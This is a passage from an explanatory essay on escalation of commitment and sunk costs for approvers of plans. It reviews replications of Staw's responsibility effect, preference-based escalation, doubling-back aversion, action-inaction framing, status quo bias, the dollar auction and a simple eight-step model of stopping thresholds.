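These older studies had no inheritors to compare with the choosers, so they say nothing about the responsibility effect. For that, the best support comes from Germany. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012), in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, used an adaptation of Staw's case in which the first division always failed. In three experiments with between 164 and 204 students each, participants could give it up to €20 million more:

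| Experiment | Own choice (€ million) | Someone else's choice (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| Third | 11.5 | 8.7 |
| Fourth | 10.1 | 7.7 |

All three differences were significant. Since nobody in these experiments saw good results, though, they can't show whether the gap is special to failure.

In a 2022 article, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt asked whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation. FORRT records it as a mixed replication of Staw because they found no evidence of "temporal stability" in the first of their two experiments. That term seems to concern how long an effect lasts more than whether it exists.

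Dhanda and colleagues also tested a bus-waiting task from a 2007 article by Wong and Kwong. In it, you are waiting for a bus with two friends, and there is a $10 bet on whether it will come soon. Either you made the bet or one of the friends made it and passed it on to you. The original study, with students in Hong Kong, found that responsibility had a large effect on willingness to continue the bet. The replication, with 568 Americans, found no effect (*p* = 0.39). It combined two of the original experiments and changed some wording, but it is hard to see why that would remove a large effect.

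The results may differ because Staw asked the choosers to write a short justification of their first decision, and Białek and colleagues did not. They thought that writing it might make people remember the case better, which would make the groups harder to compare. Schultze and colleagues kept the justification and found the effect. Perhaps people need to have argued for a choice before they feel bound by it. This is a guess, because none of these studies varied the written justification on its own, and the Polish study also differed in language and had no attention checks.

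The experiments may also vary responsibility less than they seem to. Schultze and colleagues asked participants how responsible they felt for the future of the division, on a scale from 0 to 10. Choosers averaged between 8.2 and 8.5, and inheritors between 6.0 and 7.5. Someone who takes over a job feels fairly responsible for what happens next, and a small difference in felt responsibility is unlikely to produce a large difference in spending.

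Nearly all of this evidence comes from students and online volunteers dividing imaginary money. Almost no experiments on responsibility have had real consequences, according to *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*.

Staw's original result therefore holds only in part. People do not seem, as a general rule, to put more into a failing project than a successful one. There is decent evidence that they put more into a failing project if they chose it. Where this effect appears, it is around a third to two-thirds of a standard deviation, but the Polish study and the bus experiment did not find it. The case for self-justification depends on choice making more difference after failure than after success, and neither of the two direct replications found that pattern.

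### Preference instead of responsibility

A simpler explanation is that people who choose a division tend to be people who like it.

Suppose that students who think well of the consumer division would give it $12 million of the new money, and students who think poorly of it would give it $6 million, regardless of who had picked it. Everyone who chose the division thinks well of it, so they give it $12 million on average. Other students read that somebody else chose it. If half of them would have made the same choice, they give it $9 million on average. The $3 million difference is nearly as large as the one in Staw's experiment, but it arises without any self-justification.

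Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2008), in *Preference-based escalation*, tested this explanation in two experiments. Participants who had made the first decision favoured the chosen course more strongly than those who had inherited it. But inheritors who favoured it reinvested about as much as the choosers and persisted about as long. Once the researchers took preference into account, responsibility made no further difference.

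The explanation also fits the American replication better than self-justification does. People who like a division will give it more money whether it has done well or badly, so choosers should give more than non-choosers in both cases, and they did. Staw's own data fit less well, because the gap between the two groups nearly vanished after good results. The Polish data fit neither explanation. If choosers like what they chose, they should have given more there too, unless the two divisions looked so alike that people picked one without strongly preferring it.

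In the second of the German experiments, Schultze and colleagues led the choosers to believe that their photograph and their decisions would appear in a presentation at a scientific conference. If people escalate to justify their first decision, the gap between choosers and inheritors should be larger when a mistake would be public. Instead it was €1.4 million, the smallest gap in the three experiments. This evidence against self-justification is only suggestive, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

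Preference and self-justification may overlap. People might come to like an option more because they chose it, and if they do so to feel better about the choice, some of what an experimenter records as preference is self-justification. To separate the two, the experimenter would have to know what people thought of both divisions before they chose.

Which explanation is right affects whether the choosers are making a mistake. A preference for a division is partly a forecast. Somebody who believed in 1967 that consumer products had the better future may still believe it in 1972 after five bad years, and may have reasons that don't appear on the balance sheet. Under the forward-looking rule, this person can continue, but someone who is continuing to avoid having been wrong can't, unless being seen to be wrong would do real harm later. Because the choice may reflect a preference, an inheritor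 is a good check on a chooser only if the two differ in more than taste, and replacing a decision maker with a successor who shares the same enthusiasm may change very little.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, brought together research on the causes of escalation. Pooling studies can show whether responsibility is associated with escalation across many experiments, but it is much less useful for explaining why. Self-justification, loss framing and preference all predict that people who chose a failing project will invest more in it than those who inherited it. Studies that recorded only who chose and how much they invested cannot distinguish between these explanations, even when pooled. Experiments that also measured preferences or included successful projects are more informative, but there are far fewer of them.

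### How choosers read the evidence

Most managers would ask for reports on a struggling project before putting more money into it, but the reports won't help the people who chose the project if they look only for good news. For years researchers thought such people did look only for good news, largely because of a 1987 experiment by Conlon and Parks. In the experiment, people responsible for a failure preferred information about the project's past to information about its future. Conlon and Parks took this as a sign that these people wanted to defend their decision.

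Schultze and colleagues doubted Conlon and Parks's experiment because it had only 12 people in each group and because the most popular item, a report on why past projects had succeeded or failed, is something a conscientious manager would want to see. When they asked a separate group to rate the items, that group rated this report the most useful for making a good decision. It also rated items about the past as less useful for self-justification than items about the future, the opposite of what Conlon and Parks had assumed.

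Their second experiment offered a clearer choice by letting participants read up to six of twelve expert reports on the failing division. Six reports described the poor results as temporary and recommended further investment, and six described them as permanent and recommended against it. Participants read 5.8 reports on average and divided them almost exactly evenly between the two sides, whether or not they had made the first decision. Two other experiments also found no preference for good news among people who had made that decision.

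Choosers and inheritors differed in how they judged what they had read. In the third experiment, participants rated each report for credibility, relevance and the author's expertise, and Schultze and colleagues compared the ratings with those of 20 outsiders who had no investment decision to make. Inheritors agreed with the outsiders almost perfectly. Choosers favoured the reports that supported investing, by 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This small bias accounted for roughly a third of the link between responsibility and reinvestment.

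The choosers may have already decided to invest and rated the reports to match. The fourth experiment addressed this by varying the quality of the reports. Some were sensible and others were deliberately poor, such as one that tied the division's prospects to the Argentine peso and cited a lack of impetus from the Mongolian and Tibetan markets. Good arguments for investing raised the average investment from €7.5 million to €9.8 million, and good arguments against it lowered the average from €9.7 million to €7.7 million. The choosers again rated the favourable reports more generously than the inheritors did, but this time the choosers' ratings were close to the outsiders', while the inheritors' leaned towards withdrawal. Schultze and colleagues suggest that this comparison may understate the lean towards investing in both groups, because the outsiders had themselves rated the reports against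 investing slightly higher than those in favour. The experiment shows that the quality of a report affects decisions, but it does not establish that the choosers' generous ratings caused them to invest more.

Something similar happens when managers judge people. Schultze and colleagues cite two studies from the 1980s in which participants who had selected a job applicant rated that person's later poor performance more kindly than those who had not.

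Asking for the case against a plan is therefore not enough for an approver. The choosers in these experiments asked for it and read it, but found it a little less convincing than other people did.

### When somebody else paid

Self-justification and preference both concern people who made the first choice, but large projects often continue after the people who started them have left. The Long Island Lighting Company set out in 1965 to build a nuclear power station for an estimated $70 million. It spent more than $6 billion on the plant, which never operated commercially. Few of the people who approve the final payments on such a project will have approved the first ones.

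People seem to respond to sunk costs incurred by others. Christopher Olivola reported this "interpersonal sunk-cost effect" in 2018, from eight experiments with 6,076 participants. In one case, as Białek and colleagues summarise it, people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake if somebody else had put time, effort and money into it. Similarly, most of the students who judged Arkes and Blumer's Acme Airline Company from the outside wanted the company to finish a plane that the students had no part in starting, although the plane was also nearly complete.

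Self-justification doesn't easily explain why someone would eat an unwanted cake that another person baked, because the eater has no decision to defend. Dislike of waste explains it better, since uneaten cake is wasted whoever baked it. Politeness could also explain it. But if people eat the cake to avoid hurting the baker, they are responding to a future consequence, so the strict definition of the sunk cost effect excludes their choice. The same applies when a manager continues a predecessor's project to avoid offending that predecessor, who is now the chief executive.

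Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), in *Vicarious entrapment*, examined how a successor might escalate because of another person's sunk costs. They propose that commitment can pass from one decision maker to the next through a psychological connection between them. If so, a deputy who has worked beside a project's founder for years, and knows what the founder hoped for, would be a worse judge of the project than a stranger.

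If inherited costs do affect people, Staw's comparison may understate escalation. His inheritors also knew that the company had spent $10 million on the division, and if that made them reluctant to abandon it, they were not a neutral comparison group. Białek and colleagues considered whether their own null result arose because inheritors felt as committed as choosers. They rejected this explanation because both groups gave more to the successful division than to the failing one. That does not rule it out, because people could be influenced by the money already spent and still respond more strongly to five years of profits. A third group, who learn how the two divisions are doing without hearing that either has received extra money, would show whether past spending influences people who inherit the decision.

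*Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, also found that people can escalate without having made the first choice. Responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but neither was necessary. So an approver who takes over someone else's plan has one less reason to persist with it, but may still have the others.

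## Reluctance to undo completed work

Stopping a project usually leaves the finished work in place, but reversing a step can mean destroying it. People seem to dislike doing this even when it would get them to the same goal sooner. Suppose you set out for a friend's house, turn left, and realise after a minute that you should have turned right. Carrying on will take nine more minutes, while going back past your front door and taking the other route will take seven. The psychologists Kristine Cho and Clayton Critcher suspected that many people would carry on. They explain in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Cost of Efficiency* that a walk like this one (the times are invented) gave them the idea for their research.

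In *Doubling-Back Aversion*, Cho and Critcher (2025) ran four studies with 2,524 American adults. The title refers to a reluctance to take a more efficient route to a goal when it requires undoing progress. In one study, people who had just finished an unrelated experiment had to walk through a virtual world to reach the next one. They went forward, which seemed the only way to go, until they came to a map that showed a short path and a long one. When the short path meant turning round and retracing their steps, 56.7% took the long one. When the short path involved no retracing, 31.0% still took the long one, perhaps from curiosity or because they misread the map. Retracing therefore accounts for only about 26 of the 56.7 percentage points.

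The effect was larger in a task with no walking. Participants had to think of 40 words beginning with G, and after ten words they could switch to T, an easier letter. Of those told they could do the rest of the task with T, 75% switched. Of those told that switching meant throwing out their work and starting a new task of 30 T words, only 25% switched. Both groups were choosing between 30 more G words and 30 T words, so under the forward-looking rule they should make the same choice.

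### Lost progress and a longer road ahead

Unlike the first description, the second deleted the ten words and raised the share of the task still to do from 75% to 100%. An experimenter could make either change without the other, by deleting the words but still counting the task as a quarter done, or by keeping the words and calling the remaining thirty a new task. Cho and Critcher separated the two changes in their later studies and found that each deterred people independently of the other.

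Talk of starting over made the ten completed words feel like a waste and the thirty still to come feel more like a burden. These feelings statistically accounted for the effect, although people may also call their work wasted, or the rest a burden, to explain a choice they have already made. The talk of starting over did not make participants expect a longer job. When the researchers asked how long the remaining words would take, participants knew that the T words would be quicker.

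The sunk cost effect concerns whether people give up on a goal, whereas doubling-back aversion concerns how they reach it. The word task also held past effort constant, since everyone had produced ten G words, and varied only what would happen to those words. In the earlier notation, *r* was the same in both groups, but their choices differed. Both effects probably come from a wish to avoid waste. But Critcher told the Association for Psychological Science that doubling-back aversion should be easier to overcome, because people who double back still reach their goal. That makes the drop from 75% to 25% more surprising.

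A drop of that size may not occur in a company. The tasks were short and the stakes were low, so people who acted on their dislike of starting over lost very little. The strong phrase "throwing out your work" may also have suggested to some participants that they shouldn't switch. The participants were Berkeley undergraduates and online workers, and the researchers called for tests in a broader population, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Common Cognitive Bias Gets a Name, Definition*.

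### When stopping counts as doing something

A description can also affect a decision by making one option look like action and the other like inaction. In a 2002 experiment by Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues, two football coaches each lose a match 3–0. One had fielded three new players and the other had kept the same team. 78% of participants thought the coach who made changes would feel more regret. When they learned that the teams had also lost their previous matches, only 31% thought so, because people expect a coach to do something after a defeat.

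Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, reasoned that bad news makes managers want to act, and that they will favour whichever option looks like action. They adapted the radar-blank plane scenario, in which a firm is three years into a six-year project and has spent $5 million of a $10 million budget when a rival launches a better design. In one group's version, the project would close unless they acted to authorise more money. In the other's, the firm had already set aside the whole budget, and the project would continue unless they acted to stop it. Participants rated their willingness to continue the project from 0 to 100.

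| Experiment | Continuing requires action | Stopping requires action |
|---|---|---|
| 1: 82 students in Hong Kong | 57 | 40 |
| 2: 168 Americans online | 54 | 45 |
| 3: 198 Americans online | 50 | 39 |
| 4: 152 students in Hong Kong, first answer | 54 | 47 |
| 4: the same students, second answer | 54 | 44 |

People were more willing to continue when continuing meant acting than when it meant doing nothing. The pooled difference was 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.53. This estimate includes the second answers students gave in the fourth experiment, after imagining the joy or regret they might feel. Using their first answers instead would lower it to about 0.33.

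Even that figure warrants some caution. In the first experiment, which had the largest gap, the people who had to act were authorising only one more year's money, a smaller commitment than letting the whole project continue. The later experiments removed that difference, and the gap shrank. The second experiment's result also missed the usual 5% threshold (*p* = 0.083). In at least the first two experiments, the group who could stop the project read both that it needed their authorisation and that it would continue without any action from them, which is confusing. All four experiments used the same story, and Feldman and Wong ask for tests with other stories and in real decisions before anyone draws strong conclusions.

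They also suggest that some older findings of escalation arose because investing more money looked like action. Their own results give this only limited support. In a third version of the story, they left open which choice required action, as they say Arkes and Blumer had done. Of the 101 Americans who read it, 79 thought the project would proceed if they did nothing. Their average willingness to continue was 42, much closer to that of the group that had to act to stop the project. If readers of the original story understood it the same way, a preference for action should have made them more willing to stop.

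### When nobody has to decide

Brockner, Shaw and Rubin reported in 1979 that people kept investing for longer when their investment continued automatically than when they had to actively decide to continue. This seems to conflict with Feldman and Wong's experiment, in which continuing by default reduced escalation.

A follow-up suggests how both results could be right. Rubin, Brockner and colleagues (1980), in *Factors Affecting Entry into Psychological Traps*, ran two experiments on "entrapment", their word for getting drawn into mounting costs. In the first, people paid for each tick of a counter, hoping to win a cash prize. At set points, some had to signal to the experimenter that they wanted to go on, while others showed this by doing nothing. The method made no difference. In the second, people worked on a crossword puzzle, and the experimenter periodically stopped some of them to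 ask whether they wished to continue. Those who were left alone became more entrapped.

Everyone who watched the counter had to consider stopping at some point, whether or not they had to signal to continue. With the crossword, only one group did. Being asked to decide may therefore matter more than whether continuing takes any effort. Feldman and Wong asked all of their participants to decide, right after bad news. On this reading, the findings do not conflict. People keep going by default if nobody makes them decide, but when they have to decide about something that is going badly, they lean towards the option that feels like doing something.

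This is only a reconciliation after the fact. The counter and the crossword differed in many ways besides the interruptions, and neither involved a rival's better product. A proper test would keep the project the same and separately vary whether anyone asks for a decision and which answer requires action.

The distinction matters for approvers. A plan that runs until somebody objects may never bring the approver to a decision at all. If the approver does get a report, with the bad news in it and a clear choice, the same default may do much less harm. (How to design review points around this is a later subject.)

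### Status quo bias

Once a project is running, continuing is also the status quo, and people tend to stick with an existing or previously chosen option. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser demonstrated this status quo bias in 1988 by giving people the same options in two versions, one neutral and one that presented an option as the status quo. People chose an option more often when it was presented as the status quo.

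The evidence for status quo bias has held up fairly well. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the original scenarios in two preregistered experiments, with 311 and 316 Americans. They found strong support for the bias in choices about a budget, an investment portfolio and a job at a college, but not in a choice of car colour.

Some of this behaviour is sensible outside the laboratory. Switching takes money and effort, and people often know more about what they have than about what they might get. However, Samuelson and Zeckhauser ruled out switching costs in their scenarios and still found the bias. They also found that teachers tended to keep the same split between funds in their retirement savings, even though changing it was easy and cost almost nothing. Some were no doubt content with their split, but this is a close everyday example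 of a reversible step that few people reverse.

One explanation for the reluctance to undo completed work is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. If people take the current state as their reference point, they give more weight to what they would lose by changing it than to an equal gain. Finished work could become part of that reference point, so deleting it would feel like a loss even if the work has no further use.

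But status quo bias alone cannot explain the results of the word task. Everyone was already working on G words, yet three-quarters of the people who could keep their ten words switched. Most people refused to switch only when it meant deleting something.

Status quo bias doesn't fit Feldman and Wong's results either, as they point out, since people were less willing to continue when the project would carry on by itself. Another explanation for the bias is that people expect to regret a bad result more if they caused it by acting. The football coach example may explain the mismatch, because after a run of defeats people expect to regret inaction more. The bias may therefore be strongest while a plan seems to be going tolerably well, and weaker once everyone agrees that it is failing.

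### When a rollback looks like waste

Suppose a company is three weeks into moving its customer records to a new database and has five weeks left. The staff then learn of a tool that could do the whole job in two weeks, but only if they first spend a week restoring the old database. If weekly costs and the final result are the same either way, rolling back is better because it takes three more weeks instead of five. The approved plan may even have listed the rollback as a safeguard.

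Both of Cho and Critcher's components count against rolling back the migration, which would delete three weeks of work and reduce reported progress from 38% to zero. Restoring a database also takes effort and can go wrong, and Sunderrajan (2021) notes in *Are actions better than inactions* that earlier research has found that people prefer inaction when action is costly or its outcome uncertain. The urge to act after bad news might favor a rollback, but a manager can also satisfy it by putting two more people on the existing migration, which leaves the finished work alone.

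Telling the manager that the rollback is faster may not be enough. Participants in the word task knew the T words would take less time, and most still refused to start over. Cho suggests getting people to think about the waste they can still avoid. The manager can't recover the three weeks already spent, but carrying on would waste two more. Cho and Critcher have not directly tested any way of reducing the aversion, so this suggestion is an informed guess.

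Their results do suggest some changes to how a team presents the choice. The team could compare five weeks with three instead of citing the drop from 38% to zero, which doesn't measure how much work remains. It could also list what would survive the rollback, such as corrected addresses or a record of which files caused trouble. As with the tent cloth in Zhu and Feldman's replication, people may be slightly more willing to abandon work that somebody can still use. The list helps only if it is accurate. If the rollback would also erase the corrected addresses, the comparison should include the work of correcting them again.

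Participants in the experiments were not to blame for the inefficient start, because the researchers had chosen the letter G and hidden the shorter path. A manager who picked the slow migration method would also have to admit a mistake in order to switch. Critcher expects this to make doubling back harder outside the laboratory. That is plausible, but it needs its own test because the evidence on responsibility is mixed.

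## How successive steps make reversal less likely

Most plans that need approval have many steps, and the case for turning back can weaken with each one, even if the company could undo any single step. This is partly bias and partly a real change in the remaining costs and benefits. A small model helps separate the two effects.

### A plan with eight steps

Suppose a plan is worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It has eight steps that cost 10 each, and an approver who stops it partway pays a fixed 5 in closing costs. Let *R* be the amount still to spend, *S* the amount already spent and *p* the chance of success. Under the forward-looking rule, the approver should continue if

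100*p* − *R* > −5,

which gives a stopping threshold of (*R* − 5)/100. Now suppose that past spending makes stopping feel worse, by a fraction *w* of *S*. The threshold becomes

(*R* − 5 − *wS*)/100.

An approver with a sunk-cost weight *w* of 0 has no bias. The value of 0.3 in the table is only illustrative, and real weights may be smaller. Participants in Negrini and colleagues' experiment would have a negative weight, because they were less likely to continue after a larger first investment.

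| Steps completed | Still to spend | Threshold, *w* = 0 | Threshold, *w* = 0.3 | Threshold, *w* = 0.3 and rising stopping cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.15 | −0.03 | −0.21 |
| 7 | 10 | 0.05 | −0.16 | −0.37 |

Most of the fall in the threshold happens because less remains to be spent, as in the software firm's case, and not because of bias. Between the second step and the fifth, the threshold drops by 30 points for an unbiased approver and by 39 for a biased one. An approver who would have been right to stop the plan at a 50% chance of success after two steps would be right to finish it at 30% after five. The first step makes a particularly large difference, lowering the chance an approver should require from 80% to 65%,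 because stopping after it also means closing down what has been started.

Bias changes the decision when the chance of success lies between the two thresholds. If that chance has fallen to 15% after five steps, the unbiased approver stops and the biased one continues. After six steps the biased threshold is below zero, so this approver would finish the plan even if it were certain to fail. News of higher costs could still lead to reversal. If the last two steps turned out to cost 15 each, the threshold would rise back above zero, to 7%.

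The biased approver is hardest to persuade to stop at the end, but makes the worst mistakes a little earlier. After five steps, carrying on with a 10% chance of success loses 15 more on average than stopping. After six, finishing a hopeless plan also loses 15 more, because finishing costs 20 and stopping costs 5. After seven, carrying on can lose at most 5 more than stopping.

The cost of stopping may also rise, as each step adds a contract to break or a team to retrain. If every completed step adds 3 to the closing costs, an unbiased approver has the same thresholds as in the *w* = 0.3 column, because 3 is 30% of what each step costs. After six steps, stopping costs 23 and finishing costs 20, so this approver should finish even a hopeless plan. They would be making the same decisions as a biased approver, but with good reason. The last column of the table combines the bias with the rising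 costs, and the threshold passes zero one step sooner.

The formula assumes that continuing means committing to finish. An approver who can take one more step and then reassess may reasonably continue at somewhat worse odds than the formula implies.

### Bad news that comes slowly

A falling threshold is a particular problem when a plan deteriorates gradually. Suppose the eight-step plan has an 85% chance of success at approval and loses ten points with every step. After two steps the chance is 65% and the unbiased threshold is 55%. After five steps the chance is 35% and the threshold is 25%, and after seven they are 15% and 5%. The approver seems right to continue at every review, and ends up spending all 80 on a plan that by then has a 5% chance of success. If the chance had dropped to 5% all at once after the second step, the approver would have stopped, having lost 25.

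The approver could do better by watching the trend. If an estimate has fallen by ten points at each of four reviews, it will probably fall again, so the current estimate is too high.

In his 1973 article *Social Traps*, Platt called rewards that get a little worse with each repetition "sliding reinforcers". People start doing something because it is rewarding, and as the reward declines they continue out of habit or in the hope that the old results will return. Platt's serious example was addiction, and his mild one was bacon, which by then was "artificially smoked". He doubted that bacon would ever have become a habit if it had tasted like that from the start. Because it got worse gradually, no particular breakfast was an obvious time to give it up.

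A decline may be as hard to notice when results fluctuate as when they fall steadily. In *Hyteresis and Uncertainty*, Bragger, Bragger and colleagues (1998) put people in charge of an unprofitable venture in a simulated market. Half received highly variable feedback, and the other half received steadier feedback. The first group took longer to leave, invested more often and put in more resources.

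In a follow-up, *When Success Breeds Failure*, Bragger, Bragger and colleagues (2003) found that the more often participants bought information, the sooner they left and the less they invested. This may only mean that careful people both buy more information and quit sooner with less invested. Taking part in a more profitable scenario six weeks earlier led participants to invest more once they were failing, even more than they had invested while succeeding. If the same holds within a single plan, a good start could make the plan harder to stop later.

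Uncertainty prolongs persistence in other animals too. In *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task*, both species persisted 5 to 7 times longer than was optimal, and the effect was stronger when the researchers gave no signal that a trial's length had changed. The researchers suggest that persisting helps an animal learn what to expect. The monkeys probably did not persist out of a need to justify themselves.

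How long people hold on may depend largely on what they believe about the decline. In *Equity stakes and exit*, Elfenbein, Knott and Croson (2017) gave some participants a firm's actual cash flows and the right to decide when to close it. These owners closed the firm at nearly the best time, given their beliefs. Owners who hold on too long may therefore be slow to believe that the firm is failing, but willing to close it once they do.

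*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* provides evidence that repeated investment doesn't always draw people further in. In the study, 51 people in Germany played 100 rounds of a card game based on poker, for real money. They paid to turn over shared cards one at a time and could quit before each one. With the odds of losing held constant, players were more likely to quit the more often they had already invested. But each card cost twice as much as the one before, from 10 points to 160 for the fifth, so players may have quit because of the rising price. The steps in the model all cost the same. Players were also more likely to go on if they had made the earlier investments themselves than if the computer had made them, which adds to the evidence for the responsibility effect.

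### Forecasts that keep being wrong

In many real projects, unlike the eight-step plan, the remaining cost does not shrink on schedule. Suppose a project is worth 100 when finished, and the team forecasts a cost of 40. The approver agrees, since that leaves a gain of 60. Once the 40 is spent, the project is still unfinished, and the team forecasts that another 40 will complete it. The expected gain from continuing is still 60, so the approver agrees again. After four rounds the approver has spent 160 on something worth 100, and if the fifth forecast is also 40, the case for continuing is as strong as it was at the start.

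Continuing looks right at every step, and the approver has correctly ignored past costs. The mistake is to trust each new forecast without considering the earlier missed ones, which are evidence of how reliable the new one is. A crude rule against spending more than 100 in total would have worked better, because it would have ended the project after 80 had been spent.

Suppose the approver starts out 90% sure that the forecasts are sound, meaning that each round has an 80% chance of finishing the job. The approver sees a 10% chance that the project is in deep trouble and has only a 10% chance of finishing in any round. Leaving closing costs aside, another round is worth 40 if it has more than a 40% chance of finishing the job. That chance is 73% at the start and 57% after one missed forecast, but only 32% after two. The approver should therefore give the team a second try and stop if that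 fails too. An approver who trusted the team more at the start would take longer to stop.

Lockheed Martin had a $75.5 million contract to develop a child-support computer system for California in three years. By 1995 the system was unfinished and its estimated cost had more than tripled to $260 million, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses*. These totals don't show whether anyone made this mistake, because they don't include what officials expected the remaining work to cost at each stage.

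### The dollar auction

A rival can have the same effect as an over-optimistic forecast. Shubik (1971), in *The Dollar Auction game*, described a party game in which an auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay and gets nothing. Shubik advised playing it with a large crowd in high spirits, and wrote that total payments of three to five dollars were "not uncommon" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game*, 2011).

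Platt identified two "moments of truth" in the game. When the bidding passes 50 cents, the two leading bids together exceed a dollar, and the auctioneer starts to make money. When it passes a dollar, even the winner loses money. Neither moment gives the trailing bidder a clear reason to stop.

Suppose you have bid 95 cents and your rival has bid a dollar. If you quit, you lose 95 cents. If you raise to $1.05, you lose 5 cents if the rival gives up, and $1.05 if the rival bids again and you then quit. With a chance *p* that the rival gives up, you should raise if

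*p* − 1.05 > −0.95,

or in other words if *p* is above 10%. Costanza (1984), in *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Theory of Social Traps*, uses this example to argue that each raise can look rational. The threshold was also 10% when you had bid 45 cents, and it will be 10% when you have bid five dollars. However much you have already committed, another ten cents buys a chance at a dollar, just as another 40 always seemed to buy a finished project. Smaller raises lower the threshold further, and Costanza notes that bidders often switch to smaller raises when they become unsure of winning.

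Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, showed that on average the game should not trap perfectly rational people. They worked out its equilibria, in which every bidder responds as well as possible to the others. Contrary to Shubik's conjecture, they found none in which the auctioneer can expect to collect more than the prize is worth.

In a simple auction for a dollar, two bidders must both pay their final bids. Bidding opens at five cents and rises by five cents at a time, so each raise adds ten cents to a bidder's own bid. If whoever is behind has a 10% chance of quitting at every turn, raising produces no gain or loss on average. The auction averages nine raises, and the auctioneer collects an average of 95 cents. Some auctions run much longer by chance, but the top bid passes a dollar in only about one in eight.

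Real bidders often bid more than the prize is worth. In *Competitive Escalation and Interventions*, Hafenbrädl and Woike auctioned 10 Swiss francs to groups of four students at separate computers, with real payments and no audience. The top bid passed 10 francs in six of the seven groups, and the winners lost 4.64 francs on average. Among executives with at least seven years' experience, the top bid passed 10 francs in four of seven groups.

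Love of winning is probably not the main cause. When other students played an ordinary auction, in which the runner-up pays nothing, they bid less, and only two went over 10 francs, by half a franc at most. People also learned from losing. When the groups played the dollar auction again, the top bid passed 10 francs in one student group and three executive groups. But approvers rarely get to run the same long plan twice, so they have less chance to learn this way.

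People don't always learn from escalating once. Hafenbrädl and Woike recount a class of about 70 executive MBA students who bid $54 for a $20 bill and then $2,000 for another in a second auction. The bidders did not have to pay the full $2,000, and they may have guessed that they wouldn't.

Teger's experiments, published as *Too Much Invested to Quit* in 1980, help explain why people go so far. Players entered the auction for different reasons, but their reasons became more alike as the bidding neared a dollar. They wanted to recover what they had already bid, to avoid the stigma of quitting, to show that they were the best, or to punish the other bidder for getting them into this position. Each thought the other must be crazy and was forcing them to go on, without realising that the other was under the same pressure. Undergraduates and professors played in much the same way, and those who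 bid more than a dollar included experts on game theory. Only classes of trainee military officers stood out, cheering the bidders on past a dollar and asking for more auctions.

People can become entrapped in this way without a rival. In the counter experiment by Rubin and colleagues, a player could win the prize when the counter reached a computer-generated number, so any tick might be the last one the player had to pay for.

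The eight-step model keeps *w* at 0.3 throughout, but if motives change in this way during a long plan, an approver who has no reputation at stake after the first step may have a good deal at stake after the sixth. The weight on past spending would then grow along with the spending, and the threshold would fall faster than in the table.

### Measuring how far people go past the best stopping point

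It is hard to judge whether people persist too long without knowing when they should have stopped. *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024) uses a fishing game that makes this possible to work out. Players fill a net with crab, fish or octopus. On each turn they see how much of each is on offer and choose one to add. The net can hold only one kind, so players who switch lose their catch so far. They earn 25 pence for a full net and nothing for a partly filled one. The number of turns is fixed, and the quantities on offer drift up and down, occasionally jumping or collapsing.

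Say a net has room for 30 animals and contains 18 crabs when the supply of crab falls to 2 a turn. Octopus is available at 10 a turn. If these rates hold, the player needs six more turns to fill the net with crab but three to empty it and fill it with octopus, so the player should switch to octopus.

Because the quantities change, Holton and colleagues used a program that simulates many possible futures and picks the catch that should fill the net soonest. They then measured how much better switching had to be, by the program's estimate, before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. A player with no bias would switch as soon as switching was any better. All 30 players needed a larger advantage than that. Each player's result was fairly consistent between a session in a brain scanner and another outside it.

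The bias grew as the net filled (*p* = 0.022). This growth goes beyond the falling threshold of an unbiased approver, because the program already accounts for a fuller net needing less work. The gap between players and program therefore resembles the gap between the *w* = 0 and *w* = 0.3 columns, which also widens as the steps accumulate. But the past catch may not be what held players back, because a fuller net is also closer to completion, and the completion effect would produce the same pattern. Some of the gap may also reflect poor forecasting, since the program had the exact rules by which the quantities changed, while players had to learn them from about 20 minutes of practice.

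Players could abandon a catch because its supply collapsed or because something else became more plentiful. They responded less to both changes as the net filled, but their response to better alternatives weakened faster than their response to trouble with the current catch. If approvers behave similarly, one who is deep into a plan may still notice that it is going badly but miss a better way to reach the same goal.

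Holton and colleagues suggest that attention is the cause. In the session outside the scanner, they flashed pictures of the three sea creatures on a screen before each turn and asked players where each had been. Players remembered the position of their current catch more accurately than the others, although remembering it could not affect the quantities on offer. Players with a larger difference in accuracy tended to be more reluctant to switch. The correlation was 0.50, but with only 30 people its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 0.73.

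Brain scans showed that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low at the front of the brain, followed progress towards a full net even between decisions. The researchers then gave the game to 23 patients with damage in various parts of the brain. The five with damage in this region were less inclined to persist too long, and they filled their nets in fewer turns than the other patients. They also did no worse than healthy people of the same age, though five patients are too few to say how large the benefit is.

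## When continuing is reasonable

Johannes Müller-Trede of IESE Business School points out that business students are taught that honouring sunk costs is bad, yet many would also admire perseverance after rejection and failure. Often the same behaviour could be described either way. Economists and philosophers have offered several reasons for continuing after heavy losses, and most are compatible with the forward-looking rule as long as it counts all future costs and benefits. It is less clear that these reasons excuse someone who is spending other people's money.

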